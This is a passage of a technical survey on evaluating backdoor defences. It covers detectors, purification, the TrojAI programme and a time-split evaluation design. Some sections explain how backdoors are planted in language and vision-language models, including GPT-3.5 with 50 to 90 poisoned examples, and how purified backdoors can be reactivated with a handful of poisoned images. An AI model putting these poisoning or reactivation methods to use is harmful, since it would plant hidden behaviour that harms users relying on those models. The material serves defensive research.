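Loosening the loss threshold seems likely to help with only one of the two kinds of trigger-inversion failure. PICCOLO might detect more of the conservatively trained models if it accepted triggers with a higher loss, though it might also flag more clean models, as Neural Cleanse did when Li and colleagues relaxed its requirement. A new threshold would do little to help detect an aggressively trained model if the search never gets near the trigger.

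### Detectors trained on different classes

A change in a model's training data can also affect a detector. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ARCGEN* with a detector that needs only a model's outputs. ArcGen feeds the model a fixed set of artificial inputs and uses the resulting class probabilities to predict whether the model has a backdoor. It learns both the inputs and how to classify the outputs from practice models, which the defender trains with and without backdoors.

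ArcGen is mainly designed to detect backdoors in model designs that were not among its practice models. MNTD, an earlier detector of the same type, performed poorly on such designs. On traffic-sign models with BadNets backdoors, its AUC was between 0.87 and 0.97 for the designs it had trained on, but between 0.52 and 0.57 for three new ones. ArcGen adds layers that further process the models' outputs, and trains them so that a second network can't identify which design the outputs came from.

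Yang and colleagues trained ArcGen on classifiers for ten ImageNet classes, then tested it on classifiers for ten other classes. The table compares the AUCs from this test with those from their ordinary test, in which both groups of classifiers had the same classes. All the backdoors came from BadNets.

| Design of the tested model | Among the practice models? | Same classes | Different classes |
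|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SENet18 | No | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B/32 | No | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| ViT-L/32 | No | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Changing the classes lowered the average AUC only from 0.91 to 0.89 for the familiar designs, but from 0.86 to 0.78 for the new ones. A test that changed only the classes would have missed most of the loss on the new designs. Both the data and the model designs are likely to change over several years, so an evaluation should test these changes separately and together. The differences of a few hundredths may be noise, since the AUC for ResNet18 went up.

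The results also suggest that one threshold doesn't suit all the designs. ArcGen's overall AUC with different classes was 0.76, although the average of the eight separate figures is 0.82. The overall figure probably pools all the models, and if so, scores must vary from design to design.

This test is harsher in one way than a few years of change on the web. The two sets of ten classes didn't overlap, whereas most things people photograph in one year are still there the next. But the test is much easier in other ways. All the photographs came from ImageNet, so their style and period probably changed little, and the attacks stayed the same. Both sets also had the same number of classes, and this version of ArcGen couldn't accept a model with an eleventh because the size of its internal input depends on that number.

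The amount of training required is another obstacle. The ImageNet test required 384 practice models, 128 for each of three designs. A defender could not train that many models if each took months.

### Detectors and unfamiliar attacks

To find out whether a detector depends on one family of attacks, a tester must keep the data and model designs fixed and change only the attack. Yang and colleagues did this by testing the detector ArcGen on SIG, an attack that adds faint stripes to an image. ArcGen was trained on triggers with random pixels, sizes and transparency levels, none of them made by SIG.

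On models that classify handwritten digits, ArcGen's AUC across five model designs was 0.88 to 0.97 for SIG, the unfamiliar attack, and 0.79 to 0.91 for BadNets, so SIG was easier to detect. MNTD's AUC for SIG was about 0.98 on one familiar design and 0.69 on an unfamiliar one. These results are encouraging for ArcGen, but SIG is an older attack, so they don't show how well ArcGen would detect one invented later.

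### When a defence meets a different kind of data

Some defences rely on a signal that exists only in certain kinds of data. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, found this when they adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting, where a model predicts the next values of a series, such as traffic on a set of roads. In their experiments, the attacker altered the training series so that a short pattern in recent values made the model predict a shape the attacker chose.

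There is no target class here, so they measured two errors. The clean error is the average gap between the model's forecasts and the true values. The triggered error is the average gap between its forecasts on triggered inputs and the attacker's chosen shape, so a good defence should make it large. But a defence that ruins the model also makes the triggered error large. To penalise such false successes, Nguyen and colleagues adapted the defence effectiveness rate:

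$$\text{FDER} = \frac{\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{P_0}{P}\right) - \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{C_0}{C}\right) + 1}{2}$$

where $C$ and $P$ are the clean and triggered errors after the defence, and $C_0$ and $P_0$ are the errors of the undefended victim model. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The table shows results for an attack called BackTime, which adapts its trigger to each input, on a traffic dataset. The figures are averages over three forecasting models.

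| Defence | Clean error | Triggered error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | – |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.59 |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.64 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.81 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning had almost no effect. It assumes that the loss on poisoned examples falls unusually fast, but in one forecasting model that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the losses on poisoned and clean examples became similar within the first few passes over the training data. They suggest this happened because a forecaster predicts continuous values rather than a class, and because neighbouring training examples overlap, so a poisoned stretch of the series affects many examples at once. The defence had also failed on CLIP training data, where its signal was too noisy. A new threshold would not have helped much in either case.

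The attacker poisoned only 30% of the variables in the series, so when defences that search for suspicious examples judged each example as a whole, the clean variables masked the signal. STRIP did no better than chance on the traffic data, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52.

Nguyen and colleagues' defence, TimeGuard, assesses each variable separately. It starts training on the parts of the series that look most reliable and gradually adds others. Unlike fine-tuning and PDB, it doesn't need a separate set of clean data. However, the triggered error shows only that forecasts on triggered inputs moved away from the attacker's shape, not whether they became accurate.

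Moving from photographs to traffic forecasts is a much larger change than a web dataset would undergo in a few years, so the results can show which signals are fragile, but not how quickly they would fade as web data changed.

### Purification with mismatched reference data

Most tests of purification take the defender's clean examples from the same dataset as the training data. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared such examples with ones from less convenient sources. They trained victim models on 95% of the training data, poisoned at a rate of 10%, and gave the defender reference sets equal in size to 5% of the original training set. They tested seven attacks and seven purification methods on three image datasets, running each experiment five times.

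The reference sets differed in how closely they matched the victim model's training data:

| Reference set | Source |
|---|---|
| Seen | Clean examples from the victim model's own training data |
| Held out | The 5% of the original data not used in training |
| Brightness-shifted | Images with a change in brightness that training had left out |
| Synthetic | Images from a generative model |
| External | Shrunken ImageNet photographs, for CIFAR-10 models only |

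Every method had its highest clean accuracy with the seen examples. Accuracy fell markedly with the brightness-shifted, synthetic and external images. Methods that change a small part of the model, such as the neuron-pruning method ANP, lost somewhat less accuracy than methods that fine-tune the whole model.

But the best-matched data didn't always remove the backdoor best. Fine-tuning on seen examples worked poorly against the Blended attack, and unseen images reduced its ASR further. Wei and colleagues think that unfamiliar images push the model further from its backdoored state. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation for BackdoorBench, where further training removed less of the backdoor if the model already classified the reference examples correctly. When seen examples already worked well against an attack, unfamiliar images made the results less predictable, and ASR sometimes rose.

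A defender who updates the reference data every year might therefore see ASR and clean accuracy fall together. ASR may fall because newer images change the model more, not because they are better at finding backdoors. To check this, a tester could fine-tune a never-poisoned twin on the same images and see how much accuracy it loses. The tester should also measure clean accuracy on both old and new test images, since training on newer images might reduce accuracy on the old ones and raise it on the new ones.

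Wei and colleagues propose a remedy, Guided Input Calibration, which learns to transform the reference images to better match the victim model's training data. They report that this substantially improves purification. But when a model has to keep up with changing data, making new images resemble old ones may remove some of what the developer wants the model to learn.

The external set comes from a different collection, so it is the closest of the five to reference data from another period. But its photographs were chosen to fit the same ten classes, so it introduces no new kinds of object. It also doesn't test what happens if an attacker has poisoned the reference data.

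### Backdoors that return after purification

A low ASR after purification shows that the trigger no longer works, but the model may still contain most of what it learned from the poison. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by checking how easily purified models relearned the backdoor.

They first trained victim models on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images (2,500) poisoned, then purified them. In what they call the retuning attack, they fine-tuned each purified model for five passes through 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. The set included only a few poisoned images: five for BadNets, one for Blended, two for the clean-label attack and ten for SSBA, a sample-specific attack that hides a string of text in each image.

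Any model can learn a backdoor if it trains on enough poisoned data, so the test needs controls. Min and colleagues retuned a clean model in the same way. They also included "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains the victim model on triggered images with their correct labels. No real defender could do this, but it shows what thorough removal looks like. The table gives average ASRs over the four attacks, calculated from the published results.

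| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before retuning, the purified models looked almost as safe as the clean one. Retuning with five poisoned images restored the BadNets backdoor to an ASR of 100% in all five models purified by ordinary methods. The clean model was trained on the same poisoned images, but its ASR for BadNets was only 0.2%. This is good evidence that purification had left traces of the backdoor in the other models.

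The number of poisoned images must be small enough to have little effect on a clean model. Min and colleagues found that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have greatly increased the clean model's ASR too. Even the single Blended image raised it from 0.9% to 8.1%. The same numbers may not work on another year's data, so a tester who repeats the experiment should first find a number that has little effect on a never-poisoned twin.

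A later test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, shows why this control matters. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models treated with two pruning methods regained a high ASR after further training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. The comparison included an undefended victim model but no never-poisoned one. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a new backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a quick rise in ASR could partly reflect new learning. The difference between OrthoPurify and the pruning methods is more informative, since all the treated models received the same poison.

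Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the purified model. They trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered image so that the purified model would respond as the retuned one did. This raised ASR by an average of 66 percentage points, while clean models were largely unaffected. Patterns made for one purification method had an average ASR of 32% against models purified by other methods. Training the network requires the outputs of a retuned copy of the model, which someone must first make, although Min and colleagues describe the attack as needing only queries to the model.

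### Why purification can be superficial

To explain why the backdoor returned so easily, Min and colleagues blended each purified model with its original victim model. If $W_0$ contains the victim model's weights and $W_1$ the purified model's, the blend is

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The blend is the purified model at $t = 1$ and the victim model at $t = 0$. For ordinary purification methods, ASR tended to rise by more than 20 points once the victim model's share exceeded half. With exact purification, ASR stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. The ordinary methods had apparently stopped as soon as ASR was low, leaving the model close to its backdoored state.

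Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the model further away. At each training step it takes a small step back towards the victim model, works out how to correct the errors there, and applies that correction to the current model:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the size of the step back and $L$ is the loss on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. After PAM, the same CIFAR-10 models had an average ASR of 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% afterwards. Their clean accuracy was about two points lower than that of the victim models. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR after retuning was 7.5%.

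These results may be slightly optimistic, because on CIFAR-10 the researchers used a larger $\rho$ for BadNets and the clean-label attack than for Blended and SSBA. A defender who didn't know the attack couldn't choose $\rho$ this way. However, they report that the results vary little once $\rho$ is above 0.3, and suggest choosing it by clean accuracy alone.

In a later reply, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main finding. They retuned models purified by ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models were resistant.

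But they also argue that how well PAM works depends on the kind of attack. PAM gets its reconstructed triggers from BTI-DBF, which reconstructs some triggers poorly, particularly when the backdoor's features are entangled with the normal features of the images. PAM would then push the model away from the wrong thing. The retuning test can't reveal this weakness with BadNets alone, so a tester has to repeat it with attacks that entangle these features.

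Zhu and colleagues propose that training to remove a backdoor should closely match what the model learned from the poison while overlapping as little as possible with the model's normal task. They report that BI-BAU, a method based on this principle, keeps ASR low even after attempts to reactivate the backdoor, though as with PAM, the evidence comes from the method's inventors.

### Removing a stand-in

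Some defenders avoid reconstructing the attacker's trigger by planting their own backdoor and then removing it, hoping that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested this on a model that finds documents for a search system. It reports that the defender's trigger brought up the target document in 100% of 512 training examples after planting and in 0% after removal, but that the attacker's backdoor remained.

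A defender who knew only about the stand-in would have seen a perfect result. An evaluation therefore has to measure ASR with the attacker's original trigger, before and after retuning. A researcher who planted the poison can do this easily, but a real defender doesn't know the trigger and has to rely on how well the method did in such tests.

### Poison in the next update

A developer could accidentally do something similar to the retuning attack by purifying a model and then updating it with new web data while the attacker's pages are still online. Survivability doesn't cover this case because it counts only clean updates.

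If a share $p$ of the new images is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ images contains at least one poisoned image with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Huang and colleagues planted a patch in CLIP at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 images has about a 10% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. The same calculation applies to reference data that a defender collects from the web for purification.

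The harm that one poisoned image in 10,000 would do is less clear. Min and colleagues' retuning sets contained 0.1% to 1% poisoned images for CIFAR-10 and up to 3.5% for the other datasets, and they planted the original backdoors with poisoning rates of at least 1%. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, but their models were learning a backdoor for the first time. A direct test would purify a victim model, update it with newer data containing a fixed number of poisoned examples, and increase the amount of clean data in steps. A twin model without the original backdoor would need the same purification and updates, so that the tester could distinguish a returning backdoor from a newly learned one.

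## The TrojAI programme's hidden test sets

Researchers who test their own defence can keep adjusting it until it does well on the test data. TrojAI, the US government programme whose classifiers Yan and colleagues used as a baseline, tried to prevent this by testing detectors on models that the detectors' developers never received. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, which uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor.

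TrojAI consisted of more than 20 rounds, each with its own set of models. The test team made 19,264 models in all, about half of them with backdoors. The first rounds used image classifiers, with coloured polygons as triggers. Later rounds added text classifiers, object detectors, malware classifiers, agents that navigate simulated worlds, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The triggers changed too. Some worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour, and others were filters that changed the whole picture.

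The programme tested finished models, because many organisations get their models from someone else and never see the training data. Detecting poisoned training data was almost entirely out of scope. The results are therefore more useful to someone who downloads a model than to a developer who wants to filter a web crawl.

### Training, test and holdout sets

For most rounds, the test team divided the models into three sets. It published the training set, with labels, so that teams could build their detectors. It kept the test set on NIST's servers, where a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and get a score. It also withheld a holdout set to check whether teams had overfitted the test set.

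A team can overfit a test set without seeing it, because each score gives it a little information about the models. Suppose a detector judges 80% of models correctly in the long run. On a test set of 100 models, its score would typically be off by about 4 points by chance. If a team submitted 50 equally good variants that made independent errors, the best would score about 89%. The team might think it had made progress, but that variant would probably score about 80% on the holdout set.

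Reese and colleagues checked for overfitting in the February 2021 image round by running detectors on the training, test and holdout sets. The detectors often did better on the training set than on the other two, so some teams had overfitted the public models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set and poorly on the test and holdout sets. Its fifth did worse on the training set but better on the other two, and beat the target for the round. The test results were not much better than the holdout results, so the researchers concluded that teams had not overfitted the hidden test set.

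NIST had come to the same conclusion about an earlier round, announcing in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that several teams had met the success criteria on the holdout set. That is weaker evidence, since a detector can lose some accuracy on the holdout set and still meet the criteria. Later rounds offered less chance to check. Reese and colleagues list no holdout set for five of the 27 datasets, including all three made from large language models.

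The holdout set also can't show how well a detector would perform as data change over time. Its models came from the same round as the training and test models, so it works like a random split.

### Tuning the score instead of the detector

The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor, and $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

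$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

A detector that always outputs 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, and the target was half of that. The penalty for giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, so teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities.

In the September 2022 image round, one team reduced its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 between its 30th and 44th submissions. Its AUC, which depends only on how the models are ranked, rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.966. Most of the apparent progress came from adjusting the probabilities. The programme later made AUC its main measure, which removed the incentive to make such adjustments.

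### Old detectors on new models

Teams received labelled models from each round before that round's test, whereas a real defender gets no labelled examples of next year's attacks. To approximate a time-based split, a tester has to run detectors from one round on models from a later round.

Reese and colleagues did this for the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. They present the results as heat maps and describe them in words. The table summarises their description of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, the team whose detectors transferred best.

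| Detectors built for | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
| December 2020 | Good for several detectors | Good | None good |
| February 2021 | Good for some detectors | Fair for some detectors | Good |

They consider this a success for the programme because the team's detectors worked on more rounds over time. But the improvement was on older models, which the team had already had a chance to study. On newer models, even the best team's detectors did poorly within six months. Another team, ARM-UCSD, did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the other two rounds.

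The changes between these rounds were fairly small. The December models followed the August recipe but added adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with small changes to its input. But the test team designed each round to be harder than the last, so the losses don't show how fast detectors would become outdated in ordinary use.

The researchers also tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 image models, but the detectors couldn't load the models because the PyTorch software library had changed. Comparing defences over several years therefore requires preserving the software as well as the data.

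### Results by type of model

Detection did not get steadily worse from round to round. The next table gives the average AUC of the detectors that Reese and colleagues selected for analysis. They normally required an AUC of at least 0.85, but relaxed this requirement for the network-traffic and Windows rounds because few or no detectors met it.

| Round | Task of the tested models | Detectors | Average AUC |
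|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 14 | 0.90 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 96 | 0.92 |
| December 2022 | Finding malicious PDF files | 120 | 0.95 |
| March 2024 | Finding malicious network traffic | 3 | 0.81 |
| August 2024 | Identifying how Windows malware was packed | 5 | 0.72 |
| September 2024 | Navigating a maze from memory | 17 | 0.95 |
| October 2024 | Following instructions in text | None selected | Below 0.6 for all |

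The September 2024 navigation models were much easier than the Windows models from a month earlier, so the type of model mattered more than the date. Teams also had to do substantial work to adapt a technique to each new domain.

In the language-model rounds, a flaw in the test at first made detection too easy. The test team trained models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", but a model trained on that phrase would complete it whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". The team then made subtler backdoors. In one, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to it. No detector in the October 2024 round did much better than guessing.

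### Which backdoors detectors miss

To find out what makes a backdoor hard to detect, Reese and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate each selected detector, then calculated how much each property of a model affected the tree's predictions. The choice of dataset or well-known model design often had little effect on detectors, but the type of trigger could matter a great deal.

The published accuracies often compare models that have a given trigger with all other models, including clean ones. The table compares these models only with other backdoored models, using accuracies calculated from the published figures. "Word1" and "NERPhrase" are the programme's names for two types of text trigger.

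| Round and trigger | Models with this trigger | Share detected | Share of other backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, word1 | 48 | 47% | 87% |
| January 2022, NERPhrase | about 17 | 32% | 87% |
| August 2022, object mislabelled | 36 | 67% | 93% |

The detectors in the January 2022 round had an average AUC of 0.88, yet they missed about two thirds of the models with NERPhrase triggers. If attackers switched to that known type, the same detectors would have a much lower detection rate. An evaluation should report results for each type of trigger, since the average depends on the mix of triggers the tester chose.

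Other findings were less consistent. Detectors did worse on low-accuracy models in February 2021, but worse on high-accuracy ones in September 2022. Newer designs were not always the hardest to judge. In September 2022, one team's detectors correctly judged 95% of ResNet-50 models, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNetV2 models, although MobileNetV2 is older than the vision transformer.

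The published margins of error are probably too narrow. In the August 2022 analysis, about 10,000 results came from running 70 detectors on the same 144 models, and many of the detectors were versions of one another. The tests also cover few of the possible combinations of settings. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings in the February 2021 round could produce about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300.

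### Backdoors with a low success rate

Most of the programme's scores concern backdoors that work reliably. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the test team excluded some models from the rounds for missing the criteria for accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). This kept failed attacks out of the "poisoned" group but also removed many of the partly working backdoors that might remain in a developer's model after several updates.

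Weak backdoors can still be harmful. Reese and colleagues cite BackdoorLLM, a benchmark in which even backdoors with a low attack success rate made it much easier to get past a language model's safety training.

The Android malware round of November 2023 did include some weak backdoors. Twenty detectors correctly identified 94% of the models whose backdoors succeeded less than about 17% of the time, compared with 86% of the models with stronger ones. Li and colleagues found the opposite when partial forgetting hid backdoors from Neural Cleanse. One possible reason for the difference is that some TrojAI detectors look for unusual patterns in a model's weights, which doesn't require a working trigger. But the comparison involves only about 19 weak backdoors and 41 stronger ones, and the researchers took the 17% cut-off from an analysis of the same data, so there is too little evidence to conclude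 that weak backdoors are easier to find.

### Natural trojans and the "clean" label

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some occurred when a detector mistook an inaccurate model's consistent errors for a backdoor. Others involved natural trojans, the unplanted shortcuts that Huang and colleagues also found in CC3M. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass, and note that attackers may be able to exploit such shortcuts as they would planted triggers.

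TrojAI labelled models by their history, as "poisoned" if the test team had planted a backdoor and "clean" if it had not. A detector has only the finished model, and either kind may contain an exploitable shortcut. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even the training data alone can't show whether someone planted such a shortcut.

As with CC3M, the share of a detector's alarms that count as correct depends on whether the testers are looking for attacks or for any exploitable behaviour. If they are looking for any exploitable behaviour, they must search all the clean models, not only the flagged ones, because the detector may have passed others with the same kind of shortcut.

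The test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in the input, so that planted backdoors would stand out. Ordinary models may not have been trained as carefully. If so, detectors would raise more false alarms on them than the TrojAI scores suggest.

### Scoring removal

TrojAI added rounds for purification, which it called mitigation, in 2024. A team submitted a program that treated each model, and the test team then measured ASR and accuracy. The main score was fidelity:

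$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A defence that does nothing has a fidelity of 0, and one that removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy has a fidelity of 1. A defence that lowers ASR from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 91% has a fidelity of 0.93. If it lowers ASR to zero but accuracy to 10%, its fidelity is only 0.11. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate would give that second defence 0.56, slightly more than it gives for doing nothing, so fidelity is much better for detecting that a defence has ruined the model.

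For language models, the test team replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The October 2024 round had 21 test models. The method with the highest fidelity on the published leaderboard scored 0.52, and the average ASR after treatment was 66%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an average ASR of 66% would limit fidelity to about 0.34 unless the treatment also raised the MMLU score. Whichever figure is right, the method left much of the backdoor behaviour in place. Another submission reduced ASR to about 41%, but its MMLU score was 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

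The leaderboard also gave the average MMLU score for treated models that had never had a backdoor. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed don't discuss how much performance a clean model loses when it is treated, although a developer who treats every model as a precaution will usually be treating clean ones.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could reduce the threat, but they would also reduce normal performance somewhat, and a defender could not be certain that a treated model was clean. Even a perfect fidelity score would not provide that certainty, because the test would miss unknown triggers and backdoors that return after further training, like those Min and colleagues restored.

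## A time-split evaluation worked through

TrojAI's holdout sets couldn't show how well a detector would work on models built years later. No published benchmark appears to test general backdoor defences on web-scale data split by date, so a tester would have to build one from existing datasets and attacks. Most of the steps correct a fault that researchers have already measured, though usually on smaller or different data, and the others rest on judgement.

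Suppose the tester wants to know whether a defence built by the end of 2018 would have protected CLIP models trained on web images from 2019 to 2022.

### Dating the data

The tester first needs dated web data. For images, *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) adds dates to the CommonPool index to make TiC-DataComp. For English text, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) divides 114 releases of Common Crawl by month. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) provides dated web text in 41 languages. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five smaller datasets: yearbook photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research-paper titles.

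| Dataset | Period | Size | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-DataComp | 2014–2022 | 12.7 billion image-caption pairs | Month of the first crawl that contained the pair |
| TiC-CommonCrawl, from TiC-LM | May 2013–July 2024 | 2.9 trillion tokens | Month of the crawl's release |
| DHPLT | 2011–2015, 2020–2021, 2024 | Up to 1 million documents per language and period | When the crawler downloaded the page |
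| Wild-Time | Varies, between 1930 and 2022 | Up to 2.06 million examples per dataset | Varies, such as the year of a photograph or hospital admission |

FineWeb, another large text dataset, runs from 2013 to June 2025. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used it to train models with yearly cut-offs and describes its dates as publication dates. But FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, so a tester should treat its dates as crawl dates unless there is evidence otherwise.

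The difference matters because a crawl date gives only the latest date a page could have been written. Fedorova and colleagues point out that a page crawled in 2024 may be from 2001. Old text is common in new crawls. *Dated Data* (2024) found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama, a training dataset that includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, were versions from before 2023. Internet Archive records can help date pages, but *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found records for only about 65% of the addresses in C4, a dataset made from one 2019 crawl.

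Old pages in a later test set make the test too easy. TiC-DataComp reduces this problem by keeping only the first appearance of each image-caption pair. Garg and colleagues compared the dataset's dates with the true upload times of 10,000 Flickr images and found a correlation, although other websites may differ. In TiC-CommonCrawl, the same page can appear in many months, because Li, Armandpour and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month. They worried that removing duplicates across months would also discard updated pages in which a few important facts had changed. A tester who uses this dataset should remove pages from the later sets if they also appear in earlier ones, but will have to judge how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates.

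### Freezing the defence

At the cut-off, the tester freezes the defence's code, settings, thresholds and reference data, along with any pretrained model it uses. Thresholds are included because Yan and colleagues found that a change in training settings was enough to make the detectors they tested miss backdoors. The tester also has to keep the old software, because some TrojAI detectors couldn't load later models. About 80% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed provide code.

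Li, Armandpour and colleagues prepared their data so that nothing done to an older month depended on a later one. They left out a standard quality filter because its developers had trained it on text from every month. They also chose their training settings using only the first ten monthly steps. In the CLIP example, the tester could follow the same rule by tuning the defence on data up to 2017 and checking it on data from 2018.

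Ordinary quality filters need the same treatment, even though they aren't defences. Garg and colleagues found that a popular filter, which scores images with an existing CLIP model, kept more of the older data than of the newer data. Models trained on its output did about 6 points better on standard tests than models trained on data from a simpler filter, but over 5 points worse on a test that covered different years. If such a filter discards unfamiliar new images before they reach the defence, the defence will appear to handle new images better than it does.

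The tester can't freeze what the defence's inventors knew. Even with a threshold from 2018, a detector published in 2025 may perform well on data from 2020 partly because its inventors had studied that period's attacks. One solution is to test only defences that existed at the cut-off, such as fine-pruning (2018). Another is to freeze a current defence and test it as new data and attacks appear. This is more convincing but takes years, so the choice depends on what the result is for.

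### Setting up the comparisons

The tester draws the same number of image-caption pairs from each year, say 100 million, and poisons 10,000 pairs in each sample. Equal samples keep the number and share of poisoned examples constant, although the years differ greatly in size. TiC-DataComp has about 245 million pairs from 2014 and 2.04 billion from 2021. After basic filtering, every year from 2018 to 2022 has more than 370 million pairs, so samples of 100 million are possible.

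The tester also sets aside test images from every year. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models age, held out 30% of each period's data for testing and measured later decline against a baseline, the results on held-out data from the training period. In the CLIP example, the baseline is the result for 2018.

For each year, the tester then compares four arms:

| Training data | Defence | What the arm measures |
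|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Normal accuracy, and how often the trigger works without a backdoor |
| Clean | Frozen in 2018 | Accuracy lost to the defence, and false alarms |
| Poisoned | None | Strength of the attack on that year's data |
| Poisoned | Frozen in 2018 | Strength of the attack that remains |

The clean arms use models trained in the same way as the victim models, but without poisoned data. Running all four arms on data from 2018 and one later year gives eight results, and each additional year adds four.

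This design tests whether an old defence can protect a new model. A tester could also train one model on data from 2018, purify it and test it on images from later years. That takes much less compute, but it tests whether a purified model stays safe as its inputs change. A defence could pass one test and fail the other.

### A worked example of attack success rates

The following attack success rates (ASRs) are invented. They show why the undefended arm is needed in every year. The share removed by the defence is

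$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}}$$

| | 2018 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without the defence | 98% | 41% |
| ASR with the defence | 4% | 6% |
| Share removed | 96% | 85% |

The undefended attack had become much weaker, but the share of it that survived the defence had risen from about 4% to 15%. Someone who had only the defended figures would wrongly conclude that the defence had hardly changed.

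The 6% still matters because it measures the risk from this attack in 2022, but it could understate the risk from a stronger attack. If an attacker found a trigger that restored the undefended ASR to 98%, and the defence again removed 85%, the defended ASR would be about 14%.

Results from the clean arms can change this interpretation. Suppose the trigger never produces the target answer in the 2018 twin but does so 3% of the time in the 2022 twin, perhaps because newer photographs look more like the target class. After subtracting 3 points from both of the 2022 figures, the backdoor's ASR is 38% without the defence and 3% with it. The defence therefore removes 92% of the backdoor's ASR, and more than half of the apparent decline was unrelated to the backdoor.

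Chance also affects the 6% figure. If it comes from 1,000 triggered images, its margin of error is about 1.5 points. That margin covers only the choice of test images, not differences between training runs, which Abad and colleagues found could be large.

### Changing the data and the attack

So far only the data have changed, so the tester next adds attacks published after the cut-off. With a cut-off at the end of 2018, BadNets and Blended, which date from 2017, are old attacks, and WaNet and Input-Aware are new. Testing each attack on both old and new data separates the effect of newer data from the effect of newer attacks. The shares removed in this table are also invented.

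| | 2018 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from before the cut-off | 96% | 90% |
| Attack from after the cut-off | 88% | 60% |

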